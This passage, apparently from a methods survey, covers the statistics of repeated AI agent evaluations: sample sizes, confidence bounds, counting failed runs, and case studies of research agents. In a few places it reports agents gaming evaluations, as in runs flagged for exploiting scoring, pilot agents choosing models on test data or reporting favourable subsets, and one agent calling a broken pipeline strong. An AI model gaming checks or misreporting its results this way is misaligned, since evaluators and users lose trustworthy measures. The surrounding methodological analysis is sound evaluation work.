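By the same formula, the 540 runs per task at each level of the self-checking instructions were enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations if every run finished. The measured effects of 0.08 to 0.13 were smaller and could easily be chance. Trying every combination reduced the number of runs needed for even this precision, because each run contributed to all five comparisons.

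It also matters whether a repeat means one attempt at one task or one pass through the whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, making ten passes through 500 tasks with each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst passes, and the standard deviation across passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes 2 passes with each agent, a gain of 2 points takes 9, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. Each pass contains 500 runs, so 36 passes means 18,000 runs per agent.

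*Accelerate Bench* has only 32 tasks, so chance differences between runs cancel out less than on a larger benchmark. The score is the average percentage by which the agent cuts a program's running time, and each run can last eight hours. The standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points given earlier come from three passes each by GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview, a model from Tencent. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the standard deviation on a single task averaged between 7 and 13 points, depending on the agent, while the score over all 32 tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points.

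In the current version's results, based on one pass per agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, GPT-6.1 Sol 49.2% and GPT-6 Astra 47.2%. One pass is enough to show that the Claude agent is ahead of the other two. Confirming a two-point gap between the GPT agents would take about 25 passes with each if the standard deviation is 2.5 points, and 78 if it is 4.4. A standard deviation estimated from three passes is very uncertain. A measured value of 2.5 is compatible with a true value from 1.3 to about 16. A short pilot is therefore a poor basis for choosing the number of passes unless the evaluator allows a generous margin or has figures from a larger study.

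Published comparisons rarely come close to these numbers. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on methods for improving agents. The new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points, and none of the results included an estimate of variance. Zeng and colleagues calculate from their own repeated runs that confirming such a lead takes about 5 runs of each method on a set of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A quarter of the leads were 1.2 points or less, and confirming a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs. In a simulation with one run of each of four methods on that benchmark, the truly best method scored highest 33% of the time, while a random guess would pick it 25% of the time.

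### Outcomes that never appear

Some questions concern a single agent and a rare event, such as whether it can ever solve a task. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all 15 of its runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 18%, because an agent with that rate would fail 15 times in a row about 5% of the time. For n failed runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 20% here. After three runs without a medal in an MLE-bench competition, the exact calculation shows that the true medal rate could still be as high as 63%.

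The same calculation applies to failures. Fifteen runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, which is high for an agent that works unattended. It takes 59 such runs to bring this upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

### Which failures count

A run can fail because the agent did something wrong or because a server went down, and outages are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of trials from its failure analysis because of infrastructure errors. On the earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, eight agents produced 768 scored runs, and another 341 runs ended in service failures, cancelled jobs or other infrastructure errors.

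In the current version, Liu and colleagues leave a run unscored and replace it if the infrastructure or the model provider's service stops it and automatic retries don't help. They specify the replacement in advance and keep its result, whatever it is. If a run produces wrong output, runs out of memory or time, or exceeds the model's text limits, they count that as the agent's own result. They also count a missing or unreadable submission if the agent caused it.

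*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer systems, counts everything that happens after the agent takes control, including damage the agent does to its own machine. If a run fails before that point, evaluators retry it without recording a score. If the agent's damage prevents the grading program from running, the score is zero, so an agent can't get another attempt by breaking its environment.

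A run that times out still counts, but it doesn't have to score zero. On Terminal-Bench, the grading program checks whatever work the agent has done when time runs out, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs that are graded pass. In machine-learning engineering, an agent that runs out of time may already have saved a good model.

Researchers can miscount failures when they haven't separated these cases beforehand. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) initially counted 30 lost connections as agent failures. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where agents run companies in a simulated supply chain, the program treated each failed call to a model as an order for zero goods. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's, and it made both agents look more erratic than they were. Luna's failures came from a limit on requests per minute and stopped once the researchers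 stayed within it. DeepSeek still failed seven times in the next round because it used its whole text allowance on hidden reasoning before writing an answer. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, those seven failures would count against the agent.

Runs stopped by a provider's safety system are hard to classify. In *Accelerate Bench*, this happened to three Claude Opus 5.5 runs after the system flagged their content as related to cybersecurity or biology. The agent scores 59.4% if these runs count as failures and 65.6% if those tasks are left out. A good reason to count them is that a customer with the same set-up would also have received no result. But some services pass such requests to another model, so the higher figure is useful as well.

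A replacement rule should apply to successful runs too. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a harmless network error occurs in a fifth of its runs. Replacing only the failed runs that had an error would raise its apparent success rate to about 55%. The robot researchers avoid this by discarding every run in which the camera service lost its connection, even if the robot succeeded. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) forbids replacing a failed run with a higher-scoring one, a practice that inflates published scores. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) records each rerun beside the original so that readers can check the reason for it.

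Some runs never get a score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments had scores, and its comparison of harnesses counts any unscored run as a failure. A simple check is to count the unscored runs first as failures and then as successes. If the conclusion changes, too many runs lack scores to support it.

Averaging only the completed runs can also mislead. Wiedmann and colleagues found that giving their smallest model more time increased the number of completed runs but lowered the average score, partly because weak runs that a shorter limit would have cut off were able to finish. The drop disappeared among configurations with at least three completed runs at every time limit, where the average was 0.81 with the shortest limit and 0.82 with the longest. Reporting the completion rate beside the average makes this effect visible.

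Evaluators also need a policy for runs that score well but break the task's rules. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs misused data, for example by training on the validation file. Leaving them out lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between configurations. The typical run-to-run standard deviation fell from 0.0133 to 0.0107, which alone reduces the number of runs needed for a comparison by about a third.

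### Intervals that keep a task's runs together

Suppose an agent runs five times on each of 15 tasks, as in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026). As in the 20-task simulation described earlier, treating the 75 scores as 75 separate tasks would make the interval too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

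where n is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent scores they are worth.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this share on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model. With five runs per task, those values would give a design effect of 2.2 to 4.1, so the 75 scores would carry as much information as 18 to 34 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of a consistent agent. That is reasonable for agents tested on the same tasks, but the share also rises when the tasks differ more in difficulty.

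The simplest way to get the interval right is to average the runs of each task and then calculate the standard error from the 15 task averages, as Miller recommends. Another way is the *bootstrap*, in which a program draws 15 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all five runs of each. It computes the average, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this method.

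When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the difference in their scores on each task, then compute the interval from those differences. This pairing removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. If the agents' task averages vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the comparison. In *Accelerate Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10.2 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol over 32 tasks. The paired interval was 0.1 to 18.2 points, so even a lead of that size was only just distinguishable from zero.

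With few tasks, these intervals tend to be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual clustered formulas, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The data-engineering study partly corrects for having only 15 tasks by using 2.14 standard errors instead of 1.96 in its regression analysis, and presents the intervals as descriptions of its own tasks. A fuller approach is to fit one statistical model that estimates task difficulty and the sources of variation together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such models.

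With a fixed budget, making more runs of each task also means using fewer tasks. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Making two runs of each task instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Adding new tasks is therefore a better use of the money than repeating old ones if the aim is to estimate average performance on tasks of a certain kind, but measuring consistency still requires repeated runs.

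## Finding out why runs of the same agent differ

When repeated runs show that an agent's best result is far above its typical one, the next step is to find out why, because each cause calls for a different remedy. The agent may have had too little time or money. It may have lacked an idea that the task requires, or had the idea and failed to carry it out. The harness may also have got in the way, for example by cutting important results from the model's view. Each explanation predicts something that an experiment can check:

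| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time or money | Extend the runs that failed | Many of them go on to succeed |
| A missing idea | Tell the agent the idea | Nearly all runs then do well |
| Poor execution | Compare runs that tried the same idea | Their scores still differ widely |
| An unsuitable harness | Change the harness but keep the model and budget | Success rises without extra time or tokens |

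Why an agent's runs differ is a separate question from why even its best run falls short of an expert's result. An idea that never occurs to the agent limits every run equally, so its absence can explain a weak best result but not the variation between runs.

Chance affects these experiments as much as any other comparison. Detecting a gap of one run-to-run standard deviation takes 16 runs of each version, by the formula in the previous section. Researchers often run each task only once, which can reveal only very large effects. The logs of individual runs are therefore important evidence, because they can show the step where a run went wrong.

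### ResearchGym's 15 runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) tested whether an agent could do original machine-learning research, and found a wide gap between its best and typical results. The researchers built five tasks from papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025. From the code published with each paper, they kept the data, the scoring program and the earlier methods, but removed the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a new method that beat the strongest earlier one, the *baseline*. To check that the tasks were feasible, the researchers put the removed methods back and came close to the published scores.

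The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5 in a simple harness. It ran each task three times, with 12 hours, $10 of model use and one graphics processor per run. The researchers blocked 160 web pages that might have given the answers away. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, mostly different data sets, and each task has a primary sub-task that the agent should do first.

To compare tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score on the primary sub-task by the published method's score, so 1 means the agent matched the published method. The last column here applies the same calculation to the baseline scores.

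| Task | Average of 3 runs | Best of 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching an image classifier new classes without losing old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Splitting materials-science text without breaking up chemical names | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Matching images with text when the queries are unusual | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explaining a classifier's predictions about time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
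| Choosing which past experience a reinforcement-learning program reuses | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The best-of-3 average is almost twice the average of single runs, but it is still below the baseline. Even where the best-of-3 scores were 0.94 and 0.96, the agent's new method was worse than one it had received at the start. A user would have done better to keep the baseline on four of the five tasks.

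Only one of the 15 runs (6.7%) beat the baseline. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 0.2% to 32%. But the runs are three attempts at each of five tasks, so they give less information about research tasks in general than 15 independent runs would. Counting by task, the agent beat the baseline at least once on one of the five tasks, and the 95% interval for that share is 0.5% to 72%.

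On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Unfinished work also lowers some scores in the table. In the materials task, the primary score combines two data sets, and no run finished both. One run scored 83.3 on one data set (baseline 86.1), and another scored 82.3 on the other (baseline 80.9). The best-of-3 score is only 0.49 because the run finished just one of the two data sets, though its model performed reasonably well on that one.

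### The run that beat a published method

The one successful run was on the time-series task, where the agent had to find which parts of a signal most influenced a classifier's prediction. The scoring program then replaces the most influential 10%, once with average values and once with zeros, and measures how far the prediction moves each time. A larger movement counts as better.

| Method | Average values | Zeros |
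|---|---|---|
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Published method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |

The agent clearly beat the published method on one measure but scored below even the baseline on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement over the baseline, which is the average of a 31.5% rise and an 8.4% fall. Averaging the two scores first and then comparing the averages gives a gain of 9.1% over the baseline and 4.6% over the published method. The agent is ahead by either calculation, but only if both measures count equally. The run finished only one of the task's seven sub-tasks.

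The researchers attribute the success to steady, controlled experiments, but the run's scores don't show steady progress. The agent's score on the average-value measure was 0.231 after five hours, 0.054 after seven and a half hours, and 0.126 after eight hours and ten minutes. The next recorded score, 71 minutes later, was the final 0.589. Intermediate scores on this task are hard to interpret because some may cover only part of the data. Another run scored 0.704 after five hours but only 0.357 once it had finished all five splits of the data.

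In all three runs of this task, the agent's central idea was to explain the chosen class's lead over the runner-up rather than the classifier's score for the chosen class. The runs' final scores were 0.357, 0.589 and 0.180, so this shared idea cannot account for the difference. The runs differed in how the agent smoothed the results, which type of classifier it used and how much of the evaluation it finished.

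The image-classifier task shows the same pattern. All three runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to a large model instead of the whole model, and added a penalty for overwriting what the model had already learned. One run reached 93% of the baseline's accuracy, and the others reached 21% and 4%. The successful run was at 12% until about the sixth hour, when the agent fixed a numerical fault in how it merged the add-on into the model. These two tasks are the best evidence in the study that execution, rather than a lack of ideas, made the runs differ.

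### More time, a hint and other harnesses

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested the budget explanation by continuing the best run of each task for another 12 hours with another $10. The results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. A lack of time therefore doesn't seem to be why the best runs fell short of the published methods. The experiment provides less evidence about why other runs failed, because the researchers did not extend those. The two big jumps described above came after about six and nine hours, so some failed runs might also have had a breakthrough with more time.

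Four further experiments ran each task once. The first gave the agent a short description of the withheld idea, and the second gave it a tool for running several jobs in parallel. The third replaced the agent with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, and the fourth replaced it with Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex. A dash marks a run with no valid result, which counts as zero in the average.

| Task | Original agent, average of 3 | With a hint | With parallel jobs | Claude Code | Codex |
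|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.403 | 0.885 | 0.660 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| Materials text | 0.165 | 0.829 | – | – | 0.490 |
| Images and text | 0.626 | 0.928 | – | – | 0.966 |
| Time series | 0.635 | – | – | – | 0.171 |
| Past experience | 0.141 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.497 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.533 | 0.132 | 0.240 | 0.621 |
| Sub-tasks completed | 26.5% | 56.2% | 11.2% | 43.2% | 62.6% |

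None of these 20 runs beat the baseline.

The researchers conclude from the hint experiment that execution is a bigger obstacle than ideas, because agents that were given a proven idea still did poorly. On the image-classifier task, they say the hinted run did about as well as the best unhinted one. But it is fairer to compare a single hinted run with a typical unhinted run than with the best of three. By that comparison, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.53, and the share of sub-tasks completed more than doubled. Judging by the spread of the original runs, the standard error of that 0.14 difference is roughly 0.2, so the scores are too noisy to show whether the hint helped.

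The logs support the execution explanation more strongly. In the task about reusing past experience, the hint described a model that generates artificial experience for a reinforcement-learning program to learn from. The agent's plan described the method correctly, but its generator never produced anything, and the store of artificial experience was empty at every check. The agent wrote that the pipeline was in a "strong state" when the program's average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

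In the materials task, the hinted run got a higher combined score because it finished both data sets, but its individual scores of 75.7 and 67.5 were worse than the 82.3 and 83.3 that separate unhinted runs reached. In the time-series task, the hinted agent built a close version of the withheld method and evaluated it on all five splits. The grading program rejected the results because the agent had not saved them in the expected folders. Even if accepted, its scores of 0.311 and 0.524 would have been below the baseline.

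People had made these same ideas work with the same code and data, so the hinted agents failed mostly at carrying them out. A missing idea could still explain part of the shortfall in unhinted runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe ideas as the main bottleneck in the image-classifier runs, since none of the three runs found the key step in the published method. Missing that step would limit the best result, while faulty execution would explain why two of the three runs fell far short of it.

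The parallel-jobs tool was meant to help agents use their time better, but the average fell to 0.13. Some of the failures were directly connected to the tool. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. But in the time-series task, the run failed during set-up, before any parallel work began. The experiment suggests that agents of that generation could not manage parallel work reliably, and it does not support the idea that running one job at a time had been holding them back.

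The runs with Claude Code and Codex cannot isolate the effect of the harness, because the model changed too and the budget doubled to 24 hours and $20. Codex completed far more sub-tasks than the original agent, and any of the three changes could be the reason. Claude Code has no result for images and text because the researchers threw it out after finding that the agent had combined scores from two set-ups that could not be used together.

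### Stalled jobs and repeated ideas

The logs also contain mistakes that wasted hours without showing up as errors. In one Claude Code run, a training job crashed and its log file stopped changing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the file at least six times and saw the same time stamp and size. It remarked that the time stamp was stuck, but suggested that the computer had not yet written the latest output to disk, and kept waiting. Another agent tried to clear up some duplicate processes with a command that stopped every Python program on the machine, including the agent itself.

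Faults like these can make runs of the same agent differ greatly, since one run may lose eight hours to a crash that another never has. Changes to the harness might also help, such as warning the agent when a log stops changing or preventing it from stopping processes it did not start. It is therefore hard to separate poor execution from an unsuitable harness, and only comparing runs with and without these changes would show how much of the problem they remove.

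Agents also kept returning to similar ideas under different names. In more than 20 runs of the image-classifier task, every method combined low-rank adaptation with a penalty for changing important parts of the model. The task description advised using techniques based on low-rank adaptation, so the agents were partly following instructions, although Garikaparthi and colleagues see the similarity as a failure to explore because the task left the approach open. The other tasks are better evidence of that failure, since every method for matching images with text made the model's predictions more confident, and every method for materials text protected chemical names with fixed patterns or lists of terms. This may limit the best result of many runs, because extra attempts mostly repeat the same approach.

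### Changing the harness and keeping the model

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, August 2026) compares harnesses directly, which ResearchGym does not. Agents were given 48 published research projects, each with its paper, code and data, and asked to improve on the published score. The researchers ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses. The standard one follows a single line of work. The other, which they designed, searches a tree of candidate solutions, returning to earlier ones when a line of work fails and analysing errors before the next attempt.

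With four runs per task and a limit of six hours, GPT-5's success rate rose from 9.4% in the standard harness to 33.9% in the search harness. The results for each task also give the other measures:

| GPT-5, four runs of each task | Standard harness | Search harness |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run (pass@1) | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 18.8% | 62.5% |
| Success in all four (pass^4) | 2.1% | 14.6% |
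| Average time used | 4.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Average tokens used | 11.2 million | 10.3 million |

The search harness used less time and slightly fewer tokens, so a larger budget cannot explain the gain. Differences in cheating do not explain it either. The researchers flagged 10.9% of GPT-5's runs in the standard harness for exploiting the scoring, and none in the search harness. Even if every flagged run had succeeded legitimately, the standard harness would have reached only about 20%.

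Most of the gain came from tasks that GPT-5 had never solved in the standard harness. It solved nine tasks at least once in the standard harness and 30 in the search harness, 22 of which it had not solved before. On the original nine, its average success rate rose from 50% to 64%. GPT-5 was still inconsistent in the search harness, where it solved 23 of the 48 tasks in some runs but not in others.

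The result shows that the search harness as a whole was important for GPT-5. Moukpe and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so the gain could come from the tree search, the error analysis, the handling of memory or a combination. They also adjusted the harness's limits on steps and debugging to suit the task.

Claude Sonnet 4 benefited much less, with its success rate rising from 24.5% to 30.2%. In two runs with a 12-hour limit, the search harness did slightly worse than the standard one, with 19.8% against 22.9%. Claude's average run in the search harness also shortened from 1.7 hours to 0.8 under the longer limit. A harness that greatly improves one model's results may therefore do little for another model.

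### What the 12-hour limit did

The longer limit looks at first like good evidence for the budget explanation. GPT-5's success rate in the search harness rose from 33.9% with a six-hour limit to 49.0% with a 12-hour limit. The time the runs actually used makes that reading doubtful:

| GPT-5 in the search harness | Time used, 6-hour limit | Time used, 12-hour limit | Success, 6-hour limit | Success, 12-hour limit |
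|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–24 | 0.6 hours | 0.9 hours | 35% | 50% |
| Tasks 25–48 | 4.1 hours | 5.9 hours | 32% | 48% |

The success rate rose by about 15 points in both halves of the list, although the agent used much more time in only one of them. In the first half, most of the extra time went on a single task, which the agent failed in both of its longer runs. Without that task, runs in this half averaged 0.7 hours under the longer limit. They ended long before either limit, so the longer limit cannot be why they succeeded more often.

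Chance does not convincingly explain the difference either. Based on the variation between runs of the same task, the standard error of the difference in the first half is about 4 points, though this estimate is rough because there are so few runs. A change in the agent's settings or the hosted model between the two sets of runs would fit the pattern, but the published averages are not enough to confirm it.

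The number of attempts also differed. The agent solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once in four shorter runs and 56.2% in two longer runs with a 12-hour limit. Applying the pass@k formula to the four shorter runs gives a pass@2 of 47%, so the longer runs did better when compared at two attempts each. Moukpe and colleagues warn that their design cannot separate the effect of longer runs from that of fewer attempts.

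Wiedmann and colleagues tested the effect of information about the task more thoroughly than either study did. Across their 432 configurations, it had the largest effect of the five parts they varied. DeltaML-Bench also provides little evidence about the latest models, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025.

### Routine gains and gains that need an insight

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used newer models and far more computing power. The study built AGENT4SCI from 20 scientific benchmarks in fields such as ecology, genomics and physics. For each benchmark, the agent received a working copy of the best published model and had 12 hours and eight high-end graphics processors to improve it. A separate agent then computed the held-out score.

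| Agent | Average improvement | Benchmarks improved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 14 of 20 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 16 of 20 |

On every benchmark, at least one agent made an improvement, and 67 of the 80 combinations of agent and benchmark gave one, counting reruns where an agent had saved no usable model. That is a much higher rate than one success in 15. The models were better, but the task was also easier, because AGENT4SCI let the agent keep everything that already worked and add to it, while ResearchGym removed the best method and asked for a new one.

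To see how much the results depended on luck, Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 three more times on six of the benchmarks. They also did one restricted run on each, letting the agent tune only numerical settings such as the learning rate. The first of the four unrestricted results for each benchmark comes from the main study.

| Benchmark | Improvement in four runs | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|
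| ATAT (classifying changing objects in the sky) | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9%, −0.3% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (predicting the activity of DNA) | 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4%, 6.2% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (removing noise from dark-matter data) | 7.4%, 7.7%, 7.1%, 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (predicting properties of chemical mixtures) | 11.9%, 12.4%, 10.7%, 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (finding landforms in images of Mars) | 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | 4.3% |
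| PFDelta (calculating the state of a power grid) | 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | 4.6% |

On five of the six benchmarks, the four runs ended within about three points of each other. The agent made its gains with common engineering steps, such as replacing part of the model with a stronger one. Several such steps are usually available, and a competent agent finds enough of them every time. Large gains are not necessarily due to luck, since even the very large gain on Mars-Bench recurred in every run.

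In PFDelta, the model has to predict quantities such as voltages throughout an electricity grid. Its score depends on how far the predictions violate the rule that the power entering each point must equal the power leaving it. In two of the four runs, the agent found a way to include this error in the training objective. Those runs cut the error by about 65%, and the other two cut it by about 30%.

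None of the four runs had an improvement close to the average of 47.9%, and the standard deviation of 19.6 points comes almost entirely from whether the agent found the key change. When scores fall into separate clusters like this, the most useful next step is to look for a decision that the better runs share. Here, the explanation that the weaker runs lacked the key idea fits the spread well, because it accounts for both clusters and the agent implemented the idea successfully in every run where it thought of it.

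Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from routine engineering are stable, while gains from insight vary more. The evidence for the claim about insight is four runs on one benchmark. Two discoveries in four runs are compatible with a true discovery rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. "Insight" may also be the wrong word, because adding the scoring measure to the training objective is a fairly familiar technique, and the researchers attribute the agents' gains almost entirely to engineering tricks. A safer conclusion is that results vary when a large gain depends on one step that the agent often misses.

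That one step affected the comparison between agents. The main study used the 64.4% run. If it had used the 29.4% run, Claude Opus 4.6's average over all 20 benchmarks would have been 8.7% rather than 10.4%, below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 9.6%. Sonnet's PFDelta result also came from a single run, so it is uncertain which agent ranks higher.

### Prompting for ideas and allowing more time

Zhong and colleagues then tried to make such discoveries more common by giving Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex written instructions. At the start, each agent had to review the literature and plan ambitious experiments before safe ones. During the run, it followed rules for keeping the processors busy and diagnosing failed jobs, and once an hour it answered questions about whether it was only adjusting settings.

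With the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. Opus's average also rose on the 19 benchmarks other than PFDelta, from 7.6% to 16.3%, so PFDelta is not the main reason for its gain. Opus did better with the instructions on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, but Codex did better on only 12, and on PFDelta it went from a 4.6% improvement to a 12.8% decline. These are single runs, but results varied little between runs on most of the repeated benchmarks, so Opus's broad gain is hard to attribute to luck.

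The instructions changed several things at once, so the improvement could have come from better ideas, better execution or both. Codex had plenty of room to improve its execution. Without the instructions, it typically wrote one long script within the first hour, then waited for more than a hundred experiments to finish without checking any results along the way. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed active for the full 12 hours and revised its plans as results came in. Many of the improved solutions also used more computing power for training, which may also have raised their scores.

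The researchers tested the effect of time separately by letting both agents work on two benchmarks for three days, with the instructions. On a harder version of PFDelta, Opus made most of its progress in the first 12 hours, spent the remaining 60 adjusting learning rates, and finished with an 88% reduction in error. Codex spent its first day on different models and training objectives, then had the idea of using the model's prediction as the starting point for a conventional equation solver, which reduced the error by 99.5%. The extra time gave Codex a chance to find this approach, but Opus did not find it in the same three days.

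On CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting the carbon stored in forests, Codex made no progress for nearly 40 hours and then combined dozens of models. The combination reduced the validation error by 37%, but Codex's final submission had a held-out error 25% higher than the original model's. Opus reduced the held-out error by 8.8%. In an earlier 12-hour run with the same instructions, Opus had achieved a 35.3% reduction by redesigning the model to forecast the whole period in one step instead of year by year, but it did not find that design again when it had six times as long.

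## How best-of-k reporting hides failed runs, and what to disclose

An agent that scores 0.95 in all ten of its runs has the same best-of-ten score as one that scores 0.95 once and fails nine times. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only these scores cannot tell the agents apart. Researchers can also inflate a best score unintentionally, for example by using the test data to choose the best run or by repeating failed runs. Recent studies of research agents contain examples of these practices, often with enough detail to work out their effect.

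### Choosing the winner by its test score

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) gave agents working research code for eight machine-learning problems and asked them to improve on the code's results. They tested three harnesses. The AI Scientist tries many ideas side by side, AIDE searches a tree of solutions, and Claude Code, as they prompted it, refined one line of work. They ran each harness three times on each problem, with up to 100 experiments per run, and kept whichever of the three results scored best on the test data.

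Reporting the best of k runs is oracle selection, which a real user can't do and which helps erratic agents most. On a problem about learning new classes of image without forgetting old ones, The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a best score of 0.78, compared with 0.27 for the starting code. Its best score would be the same whether all three runs reached 0.78 or two of them made the model worse. Claude Code's best score on this problem was 0.23, so readers can tell that all of its runs ended below the starting code.

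A good best score can also hide incomplete work. Claude Code tied for first place on another problem, although it stopped early so often that it completed only 7% of its planned experiments on average. Zou and colleagues report that percentage in a separate table. They kept "the best result achieved among the three rounds", which could mean either the best of three final results or the best of up to 300 versions that the agent tried.

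Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) replaced this rule in the May 2026 version of *FML-bench*. Within each run, the evaluation program now picks the version with the best validation score and tests it once on held-out data. The paper reports the average and standard deviation of three runs for each of six harnesses on each of 18 problems, or 324 runs in total. All six harnesses use GPT-5.4.

The conclusions changed as well. In the October version, exploring many ideas worked better than refining one, and The AI Scientist with Gemini came first on four of the eight problems. In the May version, the same harness tied for last, with an average improvement of 0.132 compared with 0.193 for the leader. A very simple harness, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves, reached 0.192. The number of distinct approaches an agent tried barely correlated with its final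 score. But Zou and colleagues also changed the problems, the models and the way they measured variety, and they gave every harness the same code editor. The new selection rule may therefore explain little of the difference.

The published averages and standard deviations let readers recover some of what a best-of-three figure would hide. On gCastle, one of the two problems about cause and effect, they give the following picture:

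| Harness | Average of 3 runs | Standard deviation | Best of 3, worked out from these |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA | 0.145 | 0.045 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.20 |

The AI Scientist made essentially all of its improvement in one of its three runs. Its standard deviation is 1.73 times its average, the maximum for three scores that cannot fall below zero, which is reached when two of them are zero. AIRA's average is more than twice as high, yet a best-of-three table would show the two harnesses about level, or The AI Scientist ahead.

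The May version still hides one kind of failure. Zou and colleagues count any result below the starting code as zero improvement, so a run that makes the model worse scores the same as one that leaves it unchanged. Someone who used the agent's output without checking it would end up with the worse model. Publishing the raw held-out score of every run would show which runs did damage.

Human researchers also use test data to choose which model to report. CarbonGlobe, the forest-carbon benchmark, originally used test scores to decide which saved version of a model to report. When Zhong and colleagues instead set aside a tenth of the training data for that decision, the published method's error rose about 6%, from 0.571 to 0.604. Some of the rise comes from training on less data, so the effect of selecting on test scores is probably smaller than that.

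Agents will also do this if they can access the test data. In Zhong and colleagues' pilot, which used research code as released, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, in some cases by using test data to choose models or by reporting only a favourable part of the test set. In the main study, the researchers kept the test data in a separate environment, and their auditing agents found no such cases. A paper should therefore state which data were used to choose the winner, which data produced the published score, and whether the agent could access the data behind that score.

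### Repeating runs until one produces a result

In the main AGENT4SCI study, an agent had to save a model that the evaluators could score. If it saved none, Zhong and colleagues repeated the entire run, with a new 12-hour budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed this on seven of the 20 benchmarks:

| Run that first produced a usable model | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First | 13 |
| Second | 4 |
| Third | 2 |
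| Fifth | 1 |

The 20 published scores therefore took 32 runs, 12 of which (38%) produced nothing usable. Someone who ran Gemini once on each benchmark would have had no usable result on seven of them. The published average leaves out these failures, which Zhong and colleagues say "likely inflates" Gemini's score.

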